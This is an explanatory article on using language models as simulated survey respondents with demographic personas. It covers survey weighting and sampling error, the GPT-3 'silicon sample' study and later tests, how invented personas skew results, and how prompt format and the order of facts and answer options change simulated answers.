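# Simulating public opinion with language models given demographic personas, and the biases in the results

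## What a simulated survey respondent is

A simulated survey respondent is a language model answering a questionnaire as if it were a person of a given description. The researcher writes the description, or persona, into the prompt, giving an age, sex, education, income and perhaps a political party. The researcher then adds an item, which is one survey question with its answer options, and the model picks an option. Researchers began doing this at scale with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They call the resulting set of answers a simulated, synthetic or silicon sample.

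A simulated survey respondent is a language model answering a survey question as a persona described in its prompt, such as a 30-year-old American woman with a university degree and a middle income. One World Values Survey question asks respondents which of two statements is closer to their own view. The first puts protecting the environment ahead of growth and jobs, even if growth slows and some jobs go. The second puts growth and jobs first, even if the environment suffers somewhat (the full wording is in QoG's *Protecting environment vs economic growth (%)*, a catalogue entry of the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg). Given this persona, a model might answer "protecting the environment". Nobody can check that answer, because the woman does not exist. The claim is that if a researcher runs several thousand personas, in the proportions in which such people occur in the United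 States, the percentages choosing each statement should come close to those from a survey of real Americans.

In 2011, 38.1% of the 2,180 Americans who answered this item put the environment first and 61.9% put growth first, according to *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021), from the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). For 2017, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists 2,596 people, of whom 52.6% chose the environment, 36.2% chose growth, 9.9% gave some other answer and about 1% gave none. Such a list of shares is the item's response distribution. Among people who chose one of the two statements, the environment's share rose from 38% to 59% in six years. These are raw counts, and the 2011 file has nobody under "other answer", so part of the shift may come from how the survey recorded answers. Even so, the response distribution a model has to match for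 this item depends on the date.

### How a survey gets its percentages

A pollster wants the response distribution of a whole population but can afford to question only a few thousand people. Whether their answers can stand for everyone's depends on how they were chosen. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, so each person has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* describes how Pew, a US polling organisation, draws households from the Postal Service's list of home addresses, writes to them, and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. People cannot volunteer for the panel. Opt-in polls, which let anyone sign up, are cheaper. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, acknowledges in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that they may give similar results on a question about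 all adults, but they have produced inaccurate results for young adults and rare behaviours.

Many of the people a pollster selects never answer, and they may differ from those who do. Weighting corrects part of this difference. The pollster gives each respondent a weight, which sets how much their answers count, and adjusts the weights until the sample has the same make-up as the population. In the survey that Pew Research Center ran from May 26 to June 1, 2026, 835 of the 9,750 respondents (about 9%) were under 30, compared with roughly a fifth of US adults, so on age alone each young respondent's answers have to count more than double. According to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), the benchmarks for age, gender, education, race and region come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, those for party and religion from a separate reference survey, and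 those for the 2024 vote from official returns.

A different random draw would have brought in different people and slightly different percentages. This variation is called sampling error. For a simple random sample of n people and a true share p, 95% of draws give a share within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. With 9,750 people and p at one half, that is 1.0 percentage point. Pew's stated margin is 1.4 points because unequal weights make the sample less precise. For a subgroup, such as one age band, n is the size of the subgroup, so the margin is wider. It is 2.4 points for the 3,161 respondents aged 65 and over and 4.2 points for those under 30. If a simulated result for young adults differs from Pew's by three points, sampling error in Pew's survey may therefore account for the whole difference.

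### The surveys behind most of the tests

Three surveys appear often in tests of simulated samples. Their data files include each respondent's demographic details and answers, so a researcher can write a persona for each real person and look up how that person answered.

The World Values Survey (WVS) has been conducted in waves since 1981, now about five years apart. According to the WVS, its questionnaire covers support for democracy, tolerance of foreigners and minorities, gender equality, religion, the environment, work, family and well-being. The seventh wave, in 2017–2022, surveyed more than 80,000 people in 64 countries and societies. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey*, the organisers prefer a full probability sample of people aged 18 and over and interview mainly face to face at home, though the 2017 US survey used the web and telephone. The Center for Political Studies' *World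 Values Survey (WVS)* reports that an eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026.

The American National Election Studies (ANES) have surveyed Americans about party affiliation, trust in government and voting almost every two years since 1948, according to R-bloggers' *ANES 2024 is Out! How to Analyze the Data with R* (2025). They survey eligible voters, which excludes adults who are not citizens. Interviewers try to reach the same people before and after a presidential election. ANES's *2024 Time Series Study* reports 5,521 interviews before the November 2024 election and 4,964 afterwards, most over the internet. Nearly a fifth of the questions were new that year.

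Pew's American Trends Panel, the source of the margins above, is a standing group of about 10,000 adults. Pew sends one or two surveys a month, often to only half the panel, on subjects including politics, religion, family life and technology. It runs surveys more often than the other two, so it is the best source of human answers to current questions.

All this takes money and time. Pew pays its panellists an average of $11 a survey, which for 9,750 people comes to about $107,000, not counting the cost of printing letters and making calls. The two rounds of ANES interviews in 2024–25 took more than six months. People have also become harder to reach. Response rates to telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, according to Pew figures in *Telephone Polling On The Decline* (2019). The response rate for the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate unemployment,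 dropped to 64% in November 2025, the lowest in its recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. In Pew's 2026 survey, 87% of the invited panellists answered, but only 12% of people had responded to the original recruitment survey, 74% of those Pew then invited had agreed to join the panel, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying the four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%. A low rate makes each completed interview more expensive, but it doesn't by itself make a poll wrong. The error depends on how much the people who are missing differ from respondents with the same weighting characteristics.

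A model can answer thousands of prompts in an afternoon for a small fraction of the price of a survey, and some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of asking people. Kennedy, writing for Pew Research Center, rejects the practice partly on principle. She allows that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people and give them a voice. That objection would apply even if the simulated and real percentages matched perfectly. Whether they match is an empirical question, and the answer depends first on how a language model produces its responses.

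### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. If the text consists of the 30-year-old woman's description, the WVS item with its options labelled A and B, and the word "Answer:", the model might give A, the environment, a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30. If the description is instead of a 60-year-old man who left school at 16, the two probabilities change. The persona is text placed before the question, and it affects the answer only by changing the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Researchers call this demographic conditioning.

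On many models, the researcher can set the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the program picks an answer. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the 70 to 30 split unchanged. At 0.2 the split becomes 98.6 to 1.4, and at 0 the program always picks the more likely option. A hundred runs of the same persona at 0.2 would yield one or two answers for growth, compared with about thirty at a temperature of 1. Two researchers using the same model, personas and item can therefore report quite different response distributions if they choose different temperatures.

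The probabilities also depend on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, so its probabilities reflect how text like its training material tends to continue. To get an opinion from it, the researcher writes text that the answer would naturally follow, such as a first-person self-description and then an interviewer's question. A post-trained model, such as a chatbot, is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The researcher can instruct it to answer as the woman. But the further training favours replies that suit a good assistant, which can make an answer more or less likely than it is among the public. Developers do not ordinarily train either kind of model to reproduce the opinions of a population.

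### The weighting formula

Survey and model meet in one line of arithmetic. Divide the population into groups s, such as women aged 30 to 49 with a degree. Let w(s) be each group's share of the population, with all the shares adding up to one, and let P(a | s) be the share of group s that chooses option a. Then

estimated share choosing a = Σₛ w(s) × P(a | s)

The weights w(s) come from a census or a survey, and only P(a | s) comes from the model. The researcher can get P(a | s) by having the model answer as individuals and adding up the answers (emulation), or by asking it for the group's percentage directly (estimation). Drawing personas in proportion to the population has the same effect as multiplying by w(s).

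Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of adults have a degree and 60% do not, and that the model puts the environment first for 70% of graduates and 45% of everyone else. The weighted estimate is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.55, or 55%. If the researcher ran equal numbers of both personas and forgot the weights, the estimate would be 57.5%. The weights correct the mix of people in the sample, but neither they nor a larger sample can correct a wrong P(a | s). With a million personas, the random error almost disappears and the estimate settles at 55%, even if the share among real people is different.

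If the true shares are 60% among graduates and 50% among the rest, the true overall result is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.54, and the simulation misses it by only one point. Yet the simulation is ten points too high for graduates and five too low for everyone else, so it shows a 25-point gap between the groups when the true gap is ten. The overall error is small because the two group errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel when weighted by group size.

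The formula also explains much of the method's appeal for small groups. Two sexes, four age bands, five levels of education and five racial or ethnic groups make 200 combinations. A survey of 9,750 people has an average of 49 respondents in each, though some combinations would have hardly any. A model returns a figure for every combination, but where respondents are fewest and the figure would be most useful, there are almost no human answers to test it against.

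### Matching a population, a group or a person

People use simulated respondents to estimate what a population thinks, to estimate what a group within it thinks, and to predict what a particular person would answer. Success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others. In the example above, a program that ignored the persona and answered "environment" at random 54% of the time would match the population exactly. But it would give the same result for graduates and non-graduates, whose real answers differ, and would agree with any given individual only about half the time. A program that always answered "environment" would do slightly better on individuals, getting 54% of them right, but would wrongly show the whole population giving that answer.

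Each use of simulated respondents needs its own test. Testing estimates for a population requires comparing the simulated response distribution with that of a good survey that asked the same question at about the same time. This needs to be done for many questions, since one match can be due to luck or to errors that cancel out. Testing claims about subgroups requires the same comparison within each group, allowing for the group's larger sampling error, and a comparison of the simulated and real differences between groups. Testing predictions about individuals requires pairing each persona with a real person and checking that their answers agree more often than they would by guessing.

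The uses overlap in practice. A "digital twin" is a persona modelled on one real person, but researchers also combine the answers of many twins into a poll. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that twins used this way were poor at estimating the public mood. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, another large American survey, and assessed individual answers, public opinion and subgroups separately. They found large differences in performance between models, and weaknesses in the subgroup results, which advocates often cite as a strength of synthetic respondents.

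## Choosing the attributes and drawing the personas

The weighting formula takes each group's share of the population from outside the model, so before running a simulated survey, a researcher has to decide which attributes define a group and find out how common each combination of them is. Most later work follows *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023) on both points. For this study of GPT-3, researchers at Brigham Young University wrote a short first-person backstory for each of several thousand real survey respondents and had the model answer in that person's place. The term "silicon sample" comes from this study.

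### The GPT-3 study

GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate. Without a persona, the model's answer about voting blends how each kind of person votes with how often that kind of person appears in the training text. With V for the vote and B for the backstory, the weighting formula becomes

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) × P(B)

The model's own distribution of backstories, P(B), is skewed. Argyle and colleagues replaced it by taking backstories from nationally representative survey data, mainly ANES, with one backstory for each respondent. If 12% of the respondents are Black, 12% of the backstories describe Black people, however rarely Black Americans appear in the training text. Like any weighting, this does not correct errors in P(V | B), the distribution of votes the model predicts for a given backstory.

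Everything then depends on whether P(V | B) is good enough. The researchers argued that a language model holds many biases at once, each resembling the outlook of a different group, and that a backstory selects among them. They gave the name algorithmic fidelity to the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

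- People cannot tell the model's responses from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
- A reader can work out key parts of the backstory from the response ("backward continuity").
- The response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the responses as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

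For each of these, the researchers asked for repeated support across different data, measures and groups. They set no numerical threshold, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

Their first test used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. For each of 2,107 respondents, they filled in a template with ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. A typical one begins: "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The categories were rough, with anyone from 25 to 39 described as "middle-aged" and anyone from 40 to 60 as "old". GPT-3 then wrote its own lists, at a cost of $29, and 2,873 people hired online judged the 7,675 lists from both sources. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They also guessed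 the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among three options. So GPT-3's lists did reflect the party given in the template, though less clearly than real people's lists reflected their own.

The second test is closer to a poll than the four-word list is, and later studies usually cite it. The researchers built backstories from ANES respondents in 2012, 2016 and 2020, using race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. The last two were not yet available for 2020. Each backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for that year. The researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could name each candidate and rescaled the two totals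 to sum to one. They averaged the Republican's probability across respondents to get the Republican's overall share. To compare individuals, they counted any Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes that agree | Cohen's kappa | Agreement among independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 0.69 | 59% |
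| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 0.73 | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 0.77 | 53% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 result. Agreement on individual votes was nevertheless highest that year, at 89%, although the error in the overall result was also largest, at six points against Biden. A pollster would care about that error, while a political scientist studying who votes for whom would care more about the agreement on individual votes.

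In the third test, the researchers wrote the backstory as an interview. They gave GPT-3 a 2016 ANES respondent's real answers to eleven questions, on subjects including gender, education, church and the flag, and had it generate the answer to a twelfth. They did this for 4,270 respondents, leaving out each of the twelve questions in turn, which took more than 50,000 prompts. They then measured the association between answers to each pair of questions using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The human and GPT-3 values differed by an average of 0.026 across the pairs. Pairs that were weakly related among people were also weakly related in the simulated data.

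That is a good result, but the average is of signed differences, so associations that were too strong offset others that were too weak. Also, each simulated answer was compared with the same respondent's real answers, since eleven of the twelve came from ANES. The test therefore shows that GPT-3 could fill one gap in a real person's questionnaire. It gives less reason to think the model could fill in a whole questionnaire from a few demographic facts, which someone replacing a survey would need it to do.

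### Copying real people or drawing from totals

Researchers can copy profiles from respondents only if somebody has already surveyed those people. A researcher studying a town, profession or country without a suitable survey may have only totals, such as the share of women or of people over 65. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether such totals are enough. They took the distributions of eight attributes among the 5,441 respondents in their ANES 2020 file and drew each attribute separately, so a persona's party, for example, did not depend on its race. They made 5,441 such personas and asked GPT-3.5-turbo (June 2023 version) how each would vote in the 2020 presidential election.

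About 59% of the real respondents who named one of the two main candidates chose Biden. In ten repetitions, the random personas gave Biden between 56.6% and 58.0%, averaging 57.4%. Profiles copied from the respondents gave him 55.6%. Nine of the ten random samples, but not the copied sample, were compatible with the human answers on a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain.

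The other elections suggest that, as one would expect, scrambling people's attributes doesn't make them more realistic. In 2016, 52.3% of the ANES respondents chose Clinton. The copied profiles gave 52.5% and the random ones 51.9% and 52.0%, so copying did marginally better. For 2012, both methods overestimated Obama's share. The random profiles' advantage in 2020 looks like the result of two errors partly cancelling, one in the mix of personas and one in the votes the model assigns them.

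Sun and colleagues also looked for the smallest usable sample. With 108 personas the simulation put Trump ahead, and they suggested starting from about 200. Sampling error explains most of this result. The 95% margin for 108 random draws is about nine points either way, which is as large as the simulation's error, and for 200 it is still about seven. Since all 5,441 answers cost them about 70 cents, there is little reason to use a small sample.

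The table below gives two versions of an invented population of 1,000 adults, to help explain why random personas worked at all for the vote. Both have the same totals for age and for education.

| Age | Graduates, real population | Graduates, drawn independently | Non-graduates, real population | Non-graduates, drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 | 2 | 25 | 68 | 45 |
| 22–64 | 288 | 252 | 412 | 448 |
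| 65 and over | 70 | 83 | 160 | 147 |
| Total | 360 | 360 | 640 | 640 |

Independent drawing multiplies the totals. Since 7% of the population is aged 18 to 21 and 36% has a degree, 2.5% of the personas are graduates of that age, against 0.2% of the real people. Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model puts the environment first for 70% of graduates and 45% of everyone else, whatever their age. The overall result is 54% whether the personas are drawn independently or match the real population, because it depends only on how many graduates there are. More generally, if each attribute adds its own fixed amount to the probability of an answer, the overall result depends only on the totals, so independent drawing doesn't distort it. Independent drawing can distort the result when attributes interact, for instance when a degree moves older people's opinions more than younger people's.

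The results by age group are worse. With the real mix, 46% of the youngest group, 55% of the middle group and 53% of the oldest put the environment first. With independent drawing, all three figures are 54%, because each group has the same proportion of graduates. The simulation therefore loses a real difference between age groups even if the model makes no mistakes.

Drawing attributes independently also loses the correlations between party and race and between party and religion. Black personas get the party loyalties of the whole country. "Strong Democrat" is paired with "extremely conservative" as often as their overall shares imply, and the model has to answer as that person. These errors matter less when an answer depends on a single attribute, because only that attribute's overall shares need to be right. The simulated 2020 vote was mostly unaffected because GPT-3.5 appears to have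 decided it almost entirely by party. It gave Biden 99.96% of the votes of simulated Democrats and Trump 99.22% of those of simulated Republicans, both higher than the real shares.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, drew attributes independently, knowing that some profiles would be implausible, to see how models respond across a wide range of combinations. This is reasonable for probing a model, but someone who wants to report what older Black voters think should copy profiles, or at least draw together the attributes for which a joint table exists. Copied profiles also need care, because ANES respondents do not match the adult population exactly. Chapala and colleagues left out the survey's weights, so they describe their results as about the ANES respondents, not Americans in general.

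### Letting the model invent people

Census tables rarely combine more than a few attributes, and they do not record what people enjoy, fear or believe. A language model can fluently generate these missing details. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how using them affects the results.

One study started with people drawn from census data that gave age, sex, race and state jointly, so the combinations were real. The plainest personas contained only these facts. For a second kind, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed categories. For a third, it also added details such as political affiliation and leisure interests in its own words. For the fullest kind, it wrote a free-form description of the person, starting again from the census facts. The study used six openly available models, including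 Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen, to generate about a million personas. Models then answered as these personas on the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 and on 500 questions from Pew's surveys.

In the election simulations, the plainest personas came closest to the real results, and the simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of the persona. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democrat won every state. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, whose results were presumably in the models' training data. It persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. The drift is common but not universal, since Li and colleagues found that one model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

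The personas also answered 20 other questions on consumer choices, education, entertainment and similar subjects. As the model contributed more to the personas, more of them preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The study had no human answers to these questions, so the shifts show that the persona-writing step changes the result but not how far the result is from the truth.

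An automated analysis of the descriptions found that their wording was more positive and more subjective the more freely the model wrote. Words like "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship and bad experiences were largely missing. The researchers think these cheerful, emotional biographies skew the answers. However, their design doesn't separate tone from content, and the content alone could cause the skew. For example, if the model invents too many Democrats, it will produce too many Democratic votes even if it predicts each persona's vote correctly.

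The GPT-3 study took P(B) from a real survey instead of from the model. When a model invents the personas, most of P(B) comes from the model again. The census still fixes age, sex, race and state, but the model determines how many of its 50-year-old white men in Ohio are union members, churchgoers or liberals, and nobody has checked those proportions. This also explains why extra detail helped in one study and hurt in the other. The party in an ANES backstory is what a real person told an interviewer, but the party in an invented biography is the model's guess, which the second model then treats as fact.

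### Which attributes change the answers

Adding attributes makes a persona more specific, but many attributes hardly change the answers. Argyle and colleagues removed parts of the backstory and predicted the 2016 vote again. With no backstory, agreement was at chance level because every persona got the same text. GPT-3 could predict the vote from party or from ideology, and party worked better. Without party and ideology, the other eight attributes together predicted the vote better than any one of the eight alone. Adding state or political interest made the predictions slightly worse.

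The most an attribute can contribute depends on how much people with different attributes differ in their answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this in human data with a regression, a formula fitted to predict each person's answer from their attributes. Its R² is the share of the variation in answers that the formula accounts for. In ten collections of human judgements about texts, such as how toxic a post was, how polite an email was or whether a reply was ironic, the raters' attributes accounted for between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. For the 2012 presidential vote in ANES, the figure was 72%.

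Part of that contrast comes from the data. The text collections mostly recorded only standard demographics, while the ANES regression also used attitudes and behaviour. Rating social media posts is also a different task from answering an opinion poll. But the share of variation explained by the persona variables also differed widely between ANES items. They explained 66% of the variation in approval of the president's handling of the economy, 35% in support for government aid to Black Americans, 33% in views on same-sex marriage, and 22% in views on letting police check suspects' immigration status.

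Hu and Collier then had language models predict the answers of 600 ANES respondents to 21 such items, with two versions of the profile. The models explained more of the variation on items where the regression also explained more. Where the attributes explained less than a tenth of the variation, the models often explained none. One of the best models, Tulu-2-dpo-70B, captured 81% of the variation that the regression did. None of the models beat the regression, even though it ignored interactions between attributes. However, the regression had the advantage of being fitted to the human answers, while the models had seen no examples.

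On the text ratings, adding a persona sometimes made predictions worse. GPT-4's kappa with individual raters rose from 0.12 to 0.20 for irony but fell from 0.24 to 0.20 on one set of toxicity ratings. The models date from 2023, and a newer one might use a profile better, but no model can use a profile to predict differences that don't exist among people. In a poll, a low R² means that the attributes explain little, so the groups differ little and every subgroup result lies near the overall one. The overall result may still be right, but the persona contributes little to it, and the model's default answer to the item matters more.

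Chapala and colleagues separated the attributes more finely, using a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. They gave it the same eight attributes that Sun and colleagues had used, with ten ANES 2020 items on subjects from gun laws to health insurance. They measured the distance between the simulated and human response distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

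| Profile in the prompt | Average distance from ANES |
|---|---|
| All eight attributes | 0.090 |
| Without ideology | 0.098 |
| Without ideology or party | 0.186 |
| No attributes | 0.265 |

Dropping ideology alone made little difference, presumably because party provides most of the same information. Dropping both party and ideology undid about 55% of the full profile's improvement. The remaining six attributes, which include race, age, gender and church attendance, still reduced the distance from 0.265 to 0.186.

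The researchers also tested whether the attributes affect the model's output in the right way for each group, using a measure called conditioning gain. For each attribute, they compared every simulated subgroup with its human counterpart and with the other human groups. If simulated women resemble real men as closely as they resemble real women, there is no gain from telling the model the persona's gender. Only ideology and party produced a substantial gain. The gain from every other attribute was about a tenth as large.

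Some of the missing gain for race, age or church attendance comes from the sampling, because each persona's attributes were drawn independently. Real Black and white Americans answer differently partly because they differ in party, but the simulated ones had the same mix of parties. Chapala and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a repeat with jointly drawn attributes to later work. Without that repeat, the figures support the claim that party and ideology affect GPT-4.1-mini's answers most, but not the claim that race or age affects them ten times less than it should.

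### Does party give the answer away?

Knowing that somebody is a strong Republican provides most of the information needed to predict their vote. The objection to the GPT-3 results, and to much of the later work, is that the persona nearly contained the answer, so success on such items is weak evidence of how well the method works on items that no attribute predicts so closely.

The voting results fit this objection well. In the GPT-3 study, agreement with the real vote was 97% for strong partisans in all three elections, 74% to 82% for weak partisans, and 53% to 62% for independents. The kappa for independents in 2020 was 0.02, which is about chance level. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict because they are torn between the parties and less interested in politics. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also implies that when party gave no guidance,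 the other attributes in the backstory could not make up for it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5's predictions came very close to the simple rule that Democrats vote for Biden and Republicans vote for Trump.

A better test keeps the personas fixed and changes the question. Sun and colleagues put ten other ANES questions to the same kind of random personas. The success on the vote did not carry over, as the simulated response distribution was statistically compatible with the human one on only one question, about whether government should reduce income differences. When asked whether it is better for a family if the man works and the woman stays at home, 96% of the personas answered that it makes no difference.

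The attributes aren't the only cause of the failure, though. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 learned in training to give inoffensive answers on sensitive subjects, which would make its answers inaccurate whatever the persona contains. The results for GPT-4.1-mini also suggest that the attributes aren't solely to blame. With that model, adding party and ideology brought the simulated answers much closer to the human ones on average across those ten items, none of which asks about a candidate or a party. So party helps predict more than the vote. But most of the ten items strongly divide left from right among real Americans, so they are a poor guide to subjects on which Democrats and Republicans think alike.

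In *Can Large Language Models Capture Public Opinion about Global Warming?*, Lee, Peng and colleagues (2023) simulated answers to two national climate surveys. With only demographic profiles, the simulations reproduced how people had voted for president but did poorly on their views about global warming. GPT-4 improved when the profiles also contained psychological attributes related to the issue.

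The attributes that best predict an opinion tend to be other opinions, which censuses don't measure. Even party affiliation has to come from a survey, as it does in Pew's weighting. To give personas the right mix of beliefs about climate, a researcher needs a recent sample of people who have answered questions about climate, and could have asked those people the question of interest too. Some researchers build personas from interviews or from a person's past answers, which costs even more. Simulation does save a new survey when an old one measured the right attitudes and the question of interest came up only later.

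Where a survey has already asked a similar question, Hu and Collier recommend running a regression before the simulation to see how much of the variation in human answers the available attributes explain. A researcher can then decide whether to use personas. If the attributes explain 72% of the variation, as they do for the vote, a capable model should benefit considerably from the profile. Below 10%, their results suggest that the model will gain almost nothing, and that a persona of a 30-year-old woman with a degree will mostly produce the answer the model would have given for anybody.

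## Writing the prompt, and how much its wording changes the answers

After choosing the attributes, a researcher has to turn them into text. A prompt can describe the same 30-year-old woman in at least four ways.

| Form | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Second-person instruction | "You are a 30-year-old American woman with a university degree and a middle income." |
| First-person backstory | "I am 30 years old and I live in the United States. I am a woman. I have a university degree, and my income is about average." |
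| Structured profile | "Age: 30. Gender: female. Country: United States. Education: university degree. Income: middle." |
| Interview | An interviewer asks for one fact at a time and the persona replies ("I am 30", "I am a woman"). The survey question comes last, with no reply yet. |

First-person backstories, as in the GPT-3 study, suit base models, while post-trained models usually get an instruction. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers that simulate personas. Thirty addressed the model directly, 14 described someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), four used an interview format and four wrote in the first person.

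Lutz and colleagues compared the forms by having five open post-trained models answer 100 Pew questions as members of eight groups, each defined by race and gender. They crossed three ways of assigning the role (direct instruction, third person and interview) with three ways of conveying race and gender (plain words, labelled categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia"). They left out first-person prompts because none of the five was a base model. They compared simulated and human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of the simulated response distribution has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the human one.

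The interview reduced the average distance from the human answers in four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate of the five, the distance was 0.14 with a plain direct instruction and 0.12 with the equivalent interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Third-person prompts and surnames had small effects that differed in direction between models. The choice of model mattered far more than any of these changes to the prompt. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27b did no better than random answers with most of the prompts.

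These personas contained little besides race and gender, which predict few opinions, so the format might affect answers more with a richer profile. The format mattered a great deal when models wrote self-descriptions. Told to "think of" a Hispanic man or woman, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its descriptions in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview version. But the interview also made Gemma-3-27b break character more often, by refusing or answering as an AI, and for some personas it did so every time. Models can also misread surnames. One turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to suggest a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

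### The order of the facts

Shor and colleagues kept the facts and wording of the prompt the same and changed only their order. They took 200 respondents from the 2021 wave of the Cooperative Election Study, put their demographic details and ideology in 100 random orders, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 30 policy questions each time. The share in favour varied across runs by at least 5.9 points on every question, and by ten points or more on 13 of the 30. It varied most on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, from 21% to 41%.

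Those figures compare the two most extreme runs out of a hundred. The standard deviation across runs was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so two researchers who chose different orders would usually get results a few points apart rather than twenty. The January 2026 draft reports no repeat runs with the order held fixed, so some of this variation may be noise. If each of the 200 answers were an independent random draw, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points on the abortion question, where the observed value was 4.0. By the same calculation, four of the 30 questions varied more than chance could explain. The actual noise was probably well below this maximum, since GPT-3.5 gave nearly identical answers for everyone in the same party when it simulated the 2020 vote. The experiment clearly shows that order matters on a few questions, but the size of its effect on the rest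 is uncertain.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, so researchers should repeat the test on a current one with a fixed-order control. They still treat the order as a possible influence. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes each persona by 31 attributes and always puts the 21 personal values last, directly before the question. The paper acknowledges that this order may partly explain its results.

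### The order and labels of the answers

The order of the answer options can also change a model's answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with no persona. They varied which answer appeared under which label (A, B, C and so on). With two options, a model that ignored the labels would choose A half the time, averaged over both orders. All 43 models departed substantially from this standard, and the smaller ones often favoured A heavily. Swapping the two answers to the question about sex made GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

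Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over up to 5,000 possible orders of the options per question. The base models' averaged answers were close to an even split between the options, regardless of the question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but it was closer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions. Averaging removes the effect of the labels, but it can't add an opinion that was missing from the model's probabilities. A persona may add one, but this test did not examine that.

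Later work with personas found the same sensitivity, mostly in small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved Phi-3-mini's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) reversed the options and also switched between lettered and unlettered lists, then checked whether each simulated person still gave the same answer. When software restricted the models to valid options, agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.18 for models with 1–3 billion parameters, 0.49 for 7–8 billion and 0.74 for 32–70 billion. When the researchers instead read the answer from the probabilities of the first token, even the largest models reached only 0.27.

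For a much stronger model, option order may no longer be the main problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) put policy questions to personas run on GPT-6-sol. Across seven items, the simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 31 points with the options in their original order and 33 points with the options shuffled. Shuffling did not fix the error, though individual answers may have changed more than these averages suggest. On housing, 98.8% of the personas put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people.

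The standard remedy for order effects is to vary the order of the options and average the results. Suppose a model gives "protecting the environment" 70% when it is option A and 50% when it is option B. The average is 60%, which is correct if being listed first adds as much as being listed second takes away. A question with four options has 24 possible orders, and one with five has 120. Rotation requires fewer runs than trying every order. The researcher moves the last option to the front each time, so four orders put each of four options in every position once. A scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would make little sense shuffled, so researchers reverse it instead.

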